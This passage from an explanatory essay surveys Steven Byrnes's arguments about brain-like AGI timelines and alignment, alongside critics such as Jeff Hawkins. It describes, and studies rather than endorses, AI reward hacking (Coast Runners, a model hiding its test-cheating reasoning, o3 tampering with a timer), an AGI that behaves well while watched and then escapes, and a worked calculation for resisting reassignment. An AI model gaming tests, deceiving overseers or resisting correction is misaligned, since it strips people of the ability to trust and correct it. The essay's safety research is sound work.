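His timetable also requires fast training. He expects training from random weights to adult level to take a couple of weeks. Fitting 20 years of experience into two weeks means learning 520 times as fast as a person. Computers can run faster than neurons, and many copies could learn at once and pool their results. But nobody can know whether the brain's algorithm allows such pooling until someone finds the algorithm.

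### What his critics say

The critics who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* mostly attack the figure of 0 to 30 person-years. One says that LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet engineers took many years to get from there to today's models. Byrnes later examined where those gains came from and concluded that the usual story of a long series of improvements is somewhat misleading. In his view, the real improvements came mainly from LLMs' dependence on huge amounts of data and computing, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share. That may be true, but a new method could have many problems of its own.

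The same critic expects early versions to work badly. The first might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain to match top experts. In that case, a company with a large cluster would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes accepts that early versions may work badly, but he thinks those versions won't do anything that LLMs can't already do, so hardly anyone will notice them.

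Another critic argues that evolution tends to keep a change only if it helps straight away, so if the brain's method combines 20 inventions, most of them must have been useful before the others existed. An AI with half of them might be no better than an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. A third commenter replies that engineers, unlike evolution, can copy a finished machine. If they copy a modern steam engine piece by piece, they may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece.

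Both could be right, because half of the brain's inventions might be enough to keep a mouse alive but useless for drafting a contract. That half might also be very good at controlling a robot, and Byrnes allows that an early version could make money in robotics. This would give outsiders more warning than the rest of his account suggests.

Byrnes has a weaker answer to the suggestion that developers would mix methods. They could train a brain-like system partly by imitation, or attach it to an LLM, to get useful work from an immature version. This would make its arrival more gradual. Byrnes imagines a module in a woman's brain that makes her repeat what she has heard others say in the same situation, and he thinks it would hinder her understanding. But developers could switch such a module off. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human games and then improved it through self-play. Byrnes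 also doubts that parts of the brain's design would improve LLMs much, because he thinks the important part is the cortex's algorithm and LLM researchers already know about the others. He could be right, but it is hard to predict confidently what will combine well with an unknown algorithm.

Go also provides evidence about speed. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best in only about 25 hours of training. But the first critic notes that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He also estimates that playing far better than any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing as playing at a skilled human level. If the same held for general intelligence, a group that had reached skilled human level with ten chips would need 300 to 3,000 chips to continue on the same schedule.

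### Five to 25 years

In mid-2025, Byrnes forecast that superintelligence built with the new method would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. A promising demonstration wouldn't count as arrival, although he expects the two to be close together. He left the forecast unchanged when he added a note to the post in July 2026.

He qualifies his dates heavily, saying that nobody knows when the new method will come and that he can't rule anything out. He defends his earlier dates by pointing out that the field went from having no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that a new method wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build huge data centres. He doubts that it will take less than five years because, by his account, dozens of theories of the cortex's layers contradict one another and the simulations based on them are toy models. He doesn't spend much time on the dates, since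 he thinks people should be preparing in either case.

The range is therefore one well-informed person's judgement, not based on a formal model. The first critic puts the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress on LLMs stalls. He thinks cheap computing makes a discovery more likely. By his estimate, a training run that uses as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 by 2030. Another commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a better method within 5 or 10 years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm.

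### Wiring maps and money

Neuroscientists are getting much better at mapping brains. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. A map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2026.

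A wiring map shows which neurons connect, and the size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength. But a learning rule describes how those strengths change, and the map shows each synapse at only one moment, because researchers have to slice up the tissue to make it. In the same way, an engineer couldn't learn how backpropagation works from a complete list of an LLM's weights. Maps can still rule out theories that need connections the brain doesn't have, and comparing maps of trained and untrained animals might narrow the possibilities further.

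Two cases in Carlsmith show that a detailed map of a system may not explain how it works. Researchers have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and simulating its 302 neurons takes very little computing power. Yet as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of their field on a simulated microprocessor, the 6502, which they could observe and alter as much as they liked. They found interesting patterns but couldn't work out from them how the chip processes information.

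Funding for brain-based AI is growing from a low level. Astera's promised billion dollars comes to about $100 million a year, far more than the Thousand Brains Project would have needed for its first seven employees. If a researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $100 million would pay for 200 people, who could do the 30 person-years of work Byrnes estimates in eight weeks. But his estimate covers only the work remaining once the method is clearly working, and no one can say how much work it will take to get that far.

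## Would brain-like AGI be dangerous?

Brain-like AGI could be dangerous if it planned well and wanted the wrong things, and nobody yet knows how to make sure it would want the right ones. Hawkins thinks a machine copy of the cortex would have no wish to harm anyone or take control, so he sees the danger in how people use it. Byrnes thinks such a copy would be of little use until somebody gave it a source of motivation, and that the kinds of motivation programmers know how to write today could lead to human extinction. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls it wildly over-optimistic to put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

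### A map with no wishes

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins compares the cortex to a map. People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own". In his account, the human appetite for food, sex and power comes from older parts of the brain, which engineers don't have to copy.

Hawkins accepts that useful machines need goals, since robots sent to build a base on Mars shouldn't sit idle. But he expects designers to choose those goals and add safeguards, as carmakers add automatic brakes. He argues that a machine could threaten humanity by pursuing a goal only if two unlikely things were true. It would have to obey its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. Hawkins asks why anyone would build a machine that ignored later instructions, and he thinks society can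 keep any one machine from controlling that much, just as it requires several people to launch a nuclear missile.

His later statements are similar. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2021, he said the real danger was self-replication, as in an engineered virus, and that nobody should ever build a machine that copies itself. After ChatGPT appeared, he told Sima in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’* that he worried about misinformation and warfare but saw no direct existential risk. In 2025, he added on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*) that people need to be careful about the goals they assign to these systems. Clay also focuses on risks from people in the forum thread *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, including malicious users and the concentration of power. She hopes that publishing Monty's code will help outsiders find risks early.

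Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's division between a learning cortex and an older source of goals, but disagrees about how easily designers could supply the goals. Suppose a robot on Mars needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that has run out. The robot has to think of ways to get more lubricant and pursue the promising ones. Something must mark those ideas as good, although nobody mentioned lubricant when setting the goal. In Byrnes's model of the brain, learned predictors do this by passing value back from an outcome to the steps that lead to it. A robot built this way would want whatever its predictors had learned to mark as good, which might differ from what its designers intended.

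Byrnes thinks an AGI with a model of the world but no reward would be too weak. He had once liked the idea, which a reader also suggested to him. An agent has to learn what is true and also how to think, including when to break a problem into parts and when to give up. He argues that prediction can't teach this, because an agent that predicts its own next thought makes the prediction come true whether or not the thought is useful.

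Nobody knows how much a cortex-like system could do by prediction alone. LLMs provide mixed evidence, since prediction alone gave them many abilities but developers still added reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Even if a cortex-like system could do a lot by prediction alone, somebody would probably give it goals, because people want robots that finish jobs.

### Points for going in circles

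Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if it has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), he describes two kinds of alignment failure. One is a failure of outer alignment, in which the reward function scores the wrong thing. Other researchers call this specification gaming or reward misspecification.

The standard example of a faulty reward function is a boat in the video game Coast Runners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016 in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They wanted their agent to win races, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

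This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people (or programs) start aiming for it. In a story that Byrnes retells, a Soviet factory received a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather. Suppose it had enough for 300 pairs of adult shoes, and a small child's pair took a quarter as much:

Adult shoes only: 300 pairs

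Children's shoes only: 300 × 4 = 1,200 pairs

A factory judged by its output can quadruple it by making shoes that few customers can wear, and a cleverer manager would only find that loophole sooner. Byrnes argues that nobody can train a system to find surprising solutions while reliably keeping it from finding loopholes, since both are unexpected ways to score well.

An AGI would understand what its programmers had meant, but it wouldn't necessarily act on it. Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and prove that they created humans and intended them to eat their own children. People would understand that the aliens had made a mistake and still refuse to let them correct it. Byrnes thinks programmers could in principle make an AGI that adopts their intentions, but they would have to write code that rewards it for doing so. If the reward came from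 a person pressing a button whenever the AGI behaved well, the AGI might learn to threaten that person into pressing it.

### When the agent wants something else

Even with the right reward function, the agent could come to want something else. Byrnes calls this a failure of inner alignment, and others call it goal misgeneralisation. It can happen because rewards are based only on what has already occurred, while the agent has to judge plans it has never tried. Many different goals can fit the same history of rewards. An agent punished for lying may come to dislike lying, or only to dislike getting caught. Either dislike would lead to the same behaviour until the agent found a lie that nobody would detect.

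Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed a simple version of this in 2022. They trained an agent in a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran straight past it to the end. They had rewarded the right thing, but the agent had learned to pursue something that only coincided with it during training.

More training would usually fix that agent, because it did not know that training could change it. A cleverer agent might avoid the experiences that would correct it. Similarly, a father who has never tried heroin may avoid it because he knows that it would feel very good and that he might then care more about heroin than about his children. Most people would be glad that he wants to keep his current priorities. But if engineers reward an AGI for useful research and it becomes attached to one kind of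 experiment, it may find excuses to avoid other work that it foresees would weaken the attachment. Even a perfect reward function could not correct the attachment if the AGI never did that other work.

An agent's goals can also change in meaning as it learns. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything is conscious. It reinterprets its old values in light of this belief and no longer puts human life above rocks. The example is far-fetched, but people's goals do change this way, as when someone who has lived to get into heaven stops believing in it.

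### Why curing cancer could be a dangerous goal

Byrnes expects an AGI with the wrong goal to cause serious harm because of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same means. It is usually credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An AGI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to get money and computers, to copy itself, and to stop anyone from switching it off or changing its goal. Nobody has to build these in as separate drives, just as a sick novelist may want to stay alive only to finish a book.

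A made-up example shows how this follows from ordinary planning. An AGI cares only about curing cancer and puts the chance at 60% if it keeps working. If programmers give it another job, the chance falls to 5%. It could try to stop them, but a failed attempt would set back medical AI everywhere and reduce the chance to 1%. If p is its chance of succeeding, then

Accept the new job: 0.05

Resist: 0.60 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

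Resisting is better whenever p is above 0.04 / 0.59, or about 7%. Nothing in the calculation refers to power or survival.

This answers Hawkins's question about why anyone would build a machine that ignores later instructions. A designer could build one by accident, because the machine would have reason to resist a new instruction that threatens its existing goal. This conclusion depends heavily on the machine having a single fixed goal. An AGI that wanted to do whatever its supervisor currently asked would have no such reason to resist. Byrnes agrees, and thinks programmers should aim for a "corrigible" AGI, one that wants people to stay informed and able to switch it off. But they would have to install that motive by the same error-prone process as any other.

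Hawkins's doubt that an AGI would have the resources to kill everyone is harder to dismiss. He told Fridman that wiping out humanity would be very difficult, and that nobody in the next hundred years will build a factory that can make more factories entirely unaided. Others add that an AGI that killed everyone would soon have nobody to run the power stations. Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* that by then there may be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs as capable as people, which could rebuild industry from what was left. His reply relies on his low estimate of how much computing power an AGI would need. If each AGI needed a large share of a data centre, AGIs would depend on people for much longer, and people would have more ways to stop them.

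### Fixing it until it plans around you

Byrnes says that much reinforcement learning works despite unreliable reward functions because researchers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change something. The owners of the boat, for example, could remove the targets or give points for passing markers in the right order. He expects this approach to keep working for quite a while, and to produce impressive and profitable systems even if nobody makes any progress on alignment.

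He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, much as a person packs a lunch when they expect the cafeteria to be closed. The agent would behave well while its programmers were watching and try to get beyond their reach before they noticed anything wrong. In the cancer example, a system with a 3% chance of resisting successfully cooperates, and so passes its tests. An improved version with the same goal and a 50% chance resists, and the programmers could not have predicted this from the earlier tests.

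Early in training, the AGI has more or less random wants but is too incompetent to protect them. Later it is competent enough, so the programmers depend on it wanting, by then, to let people correct it. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can design a training process that a very intelligent AGI couldn't manipulate.

He adds that loss of control could come all at once, because people seldom attempt a coup until they are fairly sure of winning. But plotters often misjudge their chances. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted more than 450 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. An AGI in an unfamiliar world might also misjudge its chances, and a failed attempt would be a very clear warning. The warning would be less useful if a more capable version arrived soon afterward, as Byrnes expects.

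### Caring about more than results

Byrnes himself qualifies this argument. Instrumental convergence comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead, when money and influence have had time to be useful. People have such preferences, but they also care about what they are doing now. Someone may refuse to lie to a friend even when the lie would help them both. People with this mixture of motives invented science and built the world economy, so an AGI might be able to do great things without seeking power at every opportunity.

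In the cancer example, suppose the AGI also dislikes deceiving its programmers, and that this counts for c on a scale where a certain cure is worth 1. Even if deception were sure to work, the AGI would refuse when

0.60 − c < 0.05, or c > 0.55

A strong enough dislike of deception therefore prevents the takeover, however capable the AGI becomes. But the AGI has to dislike deception itself rather than getting caught, since an AGI that was sure to succeed wouldn't expect to get caught. Rewards often don't distinguish between these two dislikes.

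Designers might try to build an AGI without long-term preferences. Byrnes thinks they could fail, and that if they succeeded, the AGI would get little done and lose out to a less cautious company's product. The second claim is less certain because people have a mixture of long-term and other preferences, and he doesn't know how much of the long-term kind an ambitious project requires. He says somebody needs to figure out how this mixture works in people.

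### Has imitation kept chatbots safe?

Many people now think ordinary chatbots have overcome Goodhart's law. A coding assistant asked to remove the memory leaks from a file usually won't delete all the code, even though an empty file has no leaks. Byrnes attributes this mostly to imitation. A model that learned from human text tends to do what people do, and programmers don't fix files by emptying them, so nobody had to write a reward function that captured common sense.

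Brain-like AGI wouldn't have this advantage. It would learn what to do from reward, and it would copy people only because it wanted to. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes says that LLMs and reinforcement learning agents are such different algorithms that nobody can predict the behaviour of one from the other.

LLMs trained with a lot of reinforcement learning offer a partial test. If Byrnes is right about reward, they should look for loopholes, and they have. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on programming tasks had learned to make tests pass without writing working code. It often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to hide them and went on cheating. In June 2025 METR reported that when it asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, o3 tampered with the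 timer instead. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this, and it answered no every time, so it could identify the user's intention but hadn't adopted it.

Both cases count against the idea that a machine will stay within bounds unless somebody deliberately gives it a drive to cross them, though neither shows that a model wanted power for its own sake. Baker and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides of the disagreement about correction. Penalising the model's thoughts made the cheating harder to spot without stopping it, but the researchers still found it and could keep changing the training.

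These results fit Byrnes's account of reward better than his sharp division between LLMs and other agents. If reinforcement can produce such behaviour in a system first trained by imitation, researchers can study the problem now, in systems they can still switch off. Some lessons may not carry over, because a brain-like AGI's reward learning would not build on imitation of human text.

### Would copying the brain make it easier?

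Some people expect a brain-like machine to be easier to align than an LLM. One reader of Byrnes's work suggested that it would share human common sense and morals because it would think like a human. Byrnes thinks it might share many of our concepts, but in his model morals depend on innate social drives, which an engineer who copied only the cortex would leave out.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made a better case in a 2022 essay, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*. People regularly come to care about others, although no gene can refer directly to a particular friend or child, so some process that starts with crude innate signals must be able to produce concern for real people. This is good evidence that the alignment problem has a solution. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant ideas for alignment may come from studying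 how the brain's innate circuits train the rest of the brain. But people who care about their friends have also started wars, and an AGI, unlike a person, might be able to copy itself or think a thousand times faster.

In the same forum thread, Clay makes the more practical argument that Monty's conclusions are currently easy to trace, which helps its developers find errors and add safeguards. A stored model of a mug is much easier to inspect than the weights of a transformer. Byrnes doubts that this transparency would last in an AGI, because its model of the world would have millions of entries, many of them hard to put into words, and would keep changing as it learned. Monty also has no learned motives, which are what worry Byrnes, so its transparency hasn't yet been tested on them.

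### Do agents pursue reward at all?

A member of Numenta's forum, in the thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, dismissed Byrnes's warnings as "Fear, Uncertainty, Doubt". He pointed out that the brain's decision-making circuits learn from reward and punishment signals, which are the real source of motivation. Byrnes says much the same, but the forum member did not say which signals would make a machine care about people.

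Turner has a more serious objection. According to a 2023 summary by CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, he criticises a strategy in which designers express what they want in a formula, train the AI with it, and get the AI to care only about that formula. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that making an agent care about its grading procedure is unnecessary, very hard and "anti-natural". In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, so an agent, like the father who avoids heroin, can come to care about something it encountered while learning and have no interest in the reward itself.

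Byrnes accepts much of this. He points out that if an agent's predictors forecast reward perfectly, the agent would strongly want to break into its own reward system and set the signal to the maximum. It would be perfectly inner-aligned but useless. He therefore thinks designers should judge each change in the agent's wants by whether it brings those wants closer to what the designers intended, even if the change makes the agent's reward forecasts worse.

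If Turner is right, an AGI could turn out safe despite a flawed reward function, just as a child can learn kindness from parents who often praise the wrong things. But designers couldn't simply rely on a good reward function either. They would have to know what a given reward will lead a given agent to want, and so far they have mostly found this out by training the agent and watching what it does.

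## How might brain-like AGI be made safe?

Nobody yet knows how to make brain-like AGI safe, but Byrnes describes two routes that might work in *Two paths forward* (revised 2026). In "controlled AGI", designers decide what the AGI should want and try to give it exactly that motivation. In "social-instinct AGI", they build in the innate drives behind human kindness, leave out nastier innate drives if they can, and let the AGI's goals develop from there. He thinks researchers should explore both, but he is now much more pessimistic about the first.

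### Choosing the goal directly

The goal of a controlled AGI could be narrow, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, or broad, such as making the world a better place. In either case, the AGI has to learn its concepts before anyone can attach a reward to them, so a programmer can't simply write "disaster" into the reward function.

Byrnes has sketched a way around this. The AGI watches a large number of videos, and people mark the moments that show human flourishing. These marks train a Thought Assessor, one of the learned predictors in his model of the brain, to respond when the AGI thinks about flourishing. The programmers then use its output as the reward:

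reward = output of the "flourishing" assessor for the current thought

A plan that the AGI expected to help people flourish would score well, so the AGI would want to carry it out.

The main difficulty is that the AGI keeps learning. Suppose it discovers a drug that keeps people blissful and idle, which none of the videos showed. If people go on labelling new examples, they will eventually mislabel something unfamiliar, and the AGI will pursue the mistake, as Goodhart's law predicts. If they stop, the assessor will keep relying on old concepts while the AGI's understanding of the world changes. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says both options feel unacceptable to him. He leans towards continuing to update, because people already live that way. But people change slowly and can correct one another, and a fast-learning AGI might not leave time for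 correction.

He also thinks designers could install only fairly simple or concrete goals, or goals tied to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install the goal of doing what people would want if they knew more, and the simpler substitutes are dangerous. An AGI that wants people to like its answer today will tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to brainwash them.

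### Building in social instincts

The case for social-instinct AGI starts from the fact that some people are kind. Byrnes reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. There is no comparable example in nature of a controlled AGI.

The argument gets weaker the less the AGI resembles a person. It probably wouldn't grow up in a human body or community, it might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain, and its designers would probably understand only some of the relevant circuits. They would therefore need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, and Byrnes says no textbook yet explains this. They also couldn't count on intelligence to make up for bad instincts. Byrnes contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and by all accounts good, with William Shockley, who shared a Nobel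 Prize for the transistor and later promoted racist theories of intelligence.

The two routes can overlap. Designers of a controlled AGI might add social instincts to guard against wildly unexpected behaviour, and designers of a social-instinct AGI could use tools from the controlled route to find mistakes.

### How could a brain reward compassion?

An innate circuit can't know what grief or embarrassment is, so it needs some other way to detect another person's feelings. Byrnes proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and examined its effects on everyday life in *Social drives 1* (2025). It works roughly like this:

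1. Innate detectors respond to human faces, voices, movements and touch. They switch on a signal that he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)
2. A short-term predictor learns which thoughts go with the flag. After that, just thinking about an absent friend can switch it on.
3. The cortex learns concepts of pleasure and pain from its owner's own feelings, and uses the same concepts for other people's. Thinking about a friend's pain therefore briefly sets off a faint version of one's own reaction.
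4. Because the flag is on, the circuit can distinguish this reaction from a response to one's own injury. It then issues a reward or a punishment.

Step 2 is necessary because an animal normally unlearns any fear or desire that stops predicting reward. In Byrnes's example, the brainstem can detect a big spider in view, but not one that is still in the room after you close your eyes. If only the sight of the spider caused a punishment, you would learn to feel safe with your eyes shut. A predictor that feeds into the reward function can keep the punishment going while you know the spider is there.

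Two more settings affect the result. One is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the other reflects how important the person feels to you. Put very simply,

reward = flag × friendship × importance × feeling

With made-up numbers, someone's pain might count as −0.6:

A friend: 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3

An enemy: 1 × (−1) × 0.5 × (−0.6) = +0.3

A friend you have stopped thinking about: 0 × 1 × 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0

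Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

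To copy this in software, programmers would need to identify the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI form these concepts by watching people, after which programmers would find and label them. But labels attached to learned concepts can go out of date, so the social-instinct route shares part of the main problem with controlled AGI.

### What sympathy gets wrong

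Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and the easiest way to stop the feeling is often to look away. People can also avoid it by seeing the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as better off than they are. Byrnes thinks this helps explain dehumanisation. An AGI with the same drive might learn to ignore human suffering instead of relieving it.

An AGI could also care about the wrong things. People sometimes feel sorry for teddy bears, and an AGI might similarly spend resources on the welfare of objects that feel nothing. Anyone who could fake distress could manipulate it.

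Even sympathy for the right people could lead to disaster. A powerful AGI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure. Approval reward is supposed to prevent this. Most people wouldn't force a struggling friend into a machine that simulates happiness, partly because they respect the friend's wishes and want to be someone who respects them.

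Byrnes argues that some balance between the drives should work. If sympathy is extremely strong, it overwhelms everything else, and if it is extremely weak, it does nothing, so somewhere in between it should matter without taking over. That doesn't quite follow, because sympathy might start to overwhelm the other drives before it is strong enough to do much good. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know the right setting.

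### Approval, pride and spite

Approval reward, the pleasure people feel when friends think well of them, can make them helpful and honest. It generalises to imagined approval, so a person can take pride in behaving well with nobody watching. But it also makes people seek status, and a very powerful AGI motivated by admiration could alter people's brains to get more of it.

Byrnes isn't sure whether good behaviour would survive such an imbalance of power. He is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and he notices that being tempted to lie makes him imagine getting caught. An AGI that could lie without risk might lose this inhibition. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He concludes that pride in being honest matters more to him than fear of exposure. This is plausible,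 but it rests on the introspection of one man who has never had unchecked power. He thinks motives can be robust to such power only in "a certain kind of setup".

Removing spite looks simple in Byrnes's model, since programmers could fix the friend-or-enemy setting to always be positive. An AGI would still have a reason to stop a bully, out of sympathy for the victim. But Byrnes expects side effects. In step 3, people understand a feeling in someone else by briefly simulating it, so an AGI that had never felt spite might misread people who do. It might need a little spite during training, or an artificial substitute.

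His explanation of how people enforce norms adds another complication. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader objected that a wish for approval could explain why people follow a norm, but not why anyone first punished others for breaking it. Byrnes answered with an example of two sisters who want different dinners. Each makes the other's evening worse, so each starts to see the other as an enemy and gets angry. Everyone learns that people get angry about things they dislike, and someone can then win a friend's approval by getting angry at people who do what the friend dislikes. If he is right, spite helped people start enforcing norms. An AGI without spite might follow human norms but be less inclined to defend them, which may be a good trade if people keep enforcing them.

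### An honest adviser

Byrnes currently favours building an AGI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it finds. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he can think of seem worse to him. He assumes that other groups will build brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, so the first AGI, even if it can safely cure cancer, must also help the world deal with less careful projects.

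Such an adviser has to care more about the truth than about pleasing people. Rewarding it with an honest person's approval probably wouldn't work, because it could more easily learn to seem honest than to be honest. Byrnes would instead make the AGI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. He thinks it might then come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in being like them, much as someone who loves wine may take pride in being a connoisseur. He believes his own honesty developed this way, though he is unsure of the mechanism.

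The plan could fail even if the AGI is honest, because people might not take its advice. The AGI might also care so much about the future that it escapes and acts on its own. He rejects the more common goal of a corrigible assistant partly because most people don't find it helpful when an assistant keeps arguing after they have offered to agree to disagree.

One commenter preferred to make AIs averse to risk, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley have developed. Such an AI would take a small, certain payment over a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied with an example. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, honest advice has a chance x of stopping another company's rogue AI, and failure either way destroys everything the AI cares about. Since the AI would value ruling the world at least as much as successful advice, it would prefer to rebel whenever x was below 50%, however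 cautious it was. The payment could also tempt it to give reassuring but useless advice. The commenter hoped every company would adopt the method, which would remove the rogue AI from the example. But persuading all of them might be as hard as the original problem.

### Evidence for the circuits

The rodent hypothalamus contains social circuits, so it is a reasonable place to look for social rewards. In Asterisk, Marblestone gives laughter as another example. Byrnes thinks laughter involves an innate circuit that detects mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling or play-fighting. Experiments with tickled rats have found circuits involved in this behaviour.

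The compassion circuit is still hypothetical. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that represent friend and enemy. He suspects that they are two groups that suppress each other, like the neighbouring groups in the hypothalamus that are active during hunger and fullness. The comparison shows only that the brain could have such a switch between friend and enemy.

A psychology study described by USC Dornsife gives limited support to the idea that reward can create concern for others. People began to care more about someone whose joy had been linked to rewards for themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. But the experimenters created the link, so the result isn't evidence that people have an innate link of this kind. The result also seems to conflict with Byrnes's view that desires fade once they stop predicting reward, unless the effect would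 have faded later or some other reward kept it going.

One of Byrnes's readers described a strong wish to be liked but almost no guilt or concern for others, which is surprising if sympathy and the desire for approval come from a single circuit. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have the feelings without noticing them, or might have learned to avoid them because they were too painful. The reader did remember overwhelming feelings in childhood. But a theory that can explain both sympathy and its absence needs a stricter test. For example, if researchers found the proposed cells in mice, they could silence those cells and check whether the animals lost interest in both comforting companions and provoking rivals while still responding normally to their own pain.

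### Reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to treat the design of reward functions as a field of its own. Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied how to maximise a reward, and much less often what the reward should be. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he gives curiosity, reward shaping and inverse reinforcement learning as existing examples of reward design.

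A curious agent gets a bonus for surprises:

reward = points in the game + β × error in predicting what happens next

Here β sets the strength of the agent's curiosity. The bonus can lead the agent to explore places where it hasn't yet scored any points, but can also distract it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let an agent change the channel. The agent's progress slowed badly because each new channel was a surprise.

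Reward shaping adds smaller rewards on the way to a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. The next year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a bonus of the following form doesn't change which behaviour is best:

bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

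Φ measures how promising a state is, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the target in metres. Riding 10 metres closer earns 10 points, and riding 10 metres back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing. The proof shows that adding the bonus won't create a new loophole, but the bonus can't fix a bad goal.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. A program might watch an expert driver and infer how much the driver values speed, comfort and safety. But many rewards fit the same behaviour, including one that is always zero, because then no action is better than any other. The program also has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

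An experiment by Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind in 2018 came closer to a social instinct. They changed each agent's reward so that it disliked unequal results:

reward = own reward − α × how far others are ahead − β × how far others are behind

The α term resembles envy and the β term resembles guilt. In a game where agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, guilt made them more willing to share the work. In another game, envious agents protected the apple trees by punishing others who picked too many. This suggests that simple social rewards, even unpleasant ones like envy, can improve cooperation. But the researchers gave the agents direct information about one another's rewards, so they didn't test the hardest part of Byrnes's proposal, which is how an agent could detect what somebody else feels.

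Byrnes gives this kind of research four stars out of five, or five when it aims specifically at alignment. He says the field still lacks the concepts to explain why human social instincts work as well as they do.

### Raising an AGI well

Another popular suggestion is to raise an AGI in a loving family. Byrnes points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with gruesome results. Kind treatment makes a child kind only if the child has something innate that responds to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in an old blog post and said that programming unconditional kindness would be easier than programming kindness that depends on having good parents.

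An AGI that keeps learning might lose the good behaviour it learned in a protected early environment, even if its innate drives are suitable. It will eventually leave that environment, and everything it experiences afterwards will train it too. Byrnes compares it to a grown child who moves to a distant city and drops habits that only worked at home. As a first approximation, he expects the AGI's innate drives and the real world to determine its adult behaviour, whatever its programmers taught it early on.

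He thinks childhood still has some influence. People who grow up in different cultures often keep different ideas about a good life, and severe early neglect can do lasting harm. An AGI might also do something irreversible, or rewrite its own code to preserve its early desires, before later experience could change them. A good upbringing might therefore matter a lot if the AGI acts soon, but it can't be the only safeguard.

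It could also be slow. If an AGI learns 1,000 times as fast as a person, 20 years of experience take about a week. But if the training includes 5,000 hours of conversation at human speed, those hours alone take

5,000 / 24 ≈ 208 days

Ten copies could cut this to about three weeks by talking to different people and pooling what they learned. Byrnes suggests using mostly videos, since programmers can speed them up and choose which people the AGI admires. He considers Jilk and colleagues (2017) more careful than most supporters of the family approach. They would also install human-like social instincts first.

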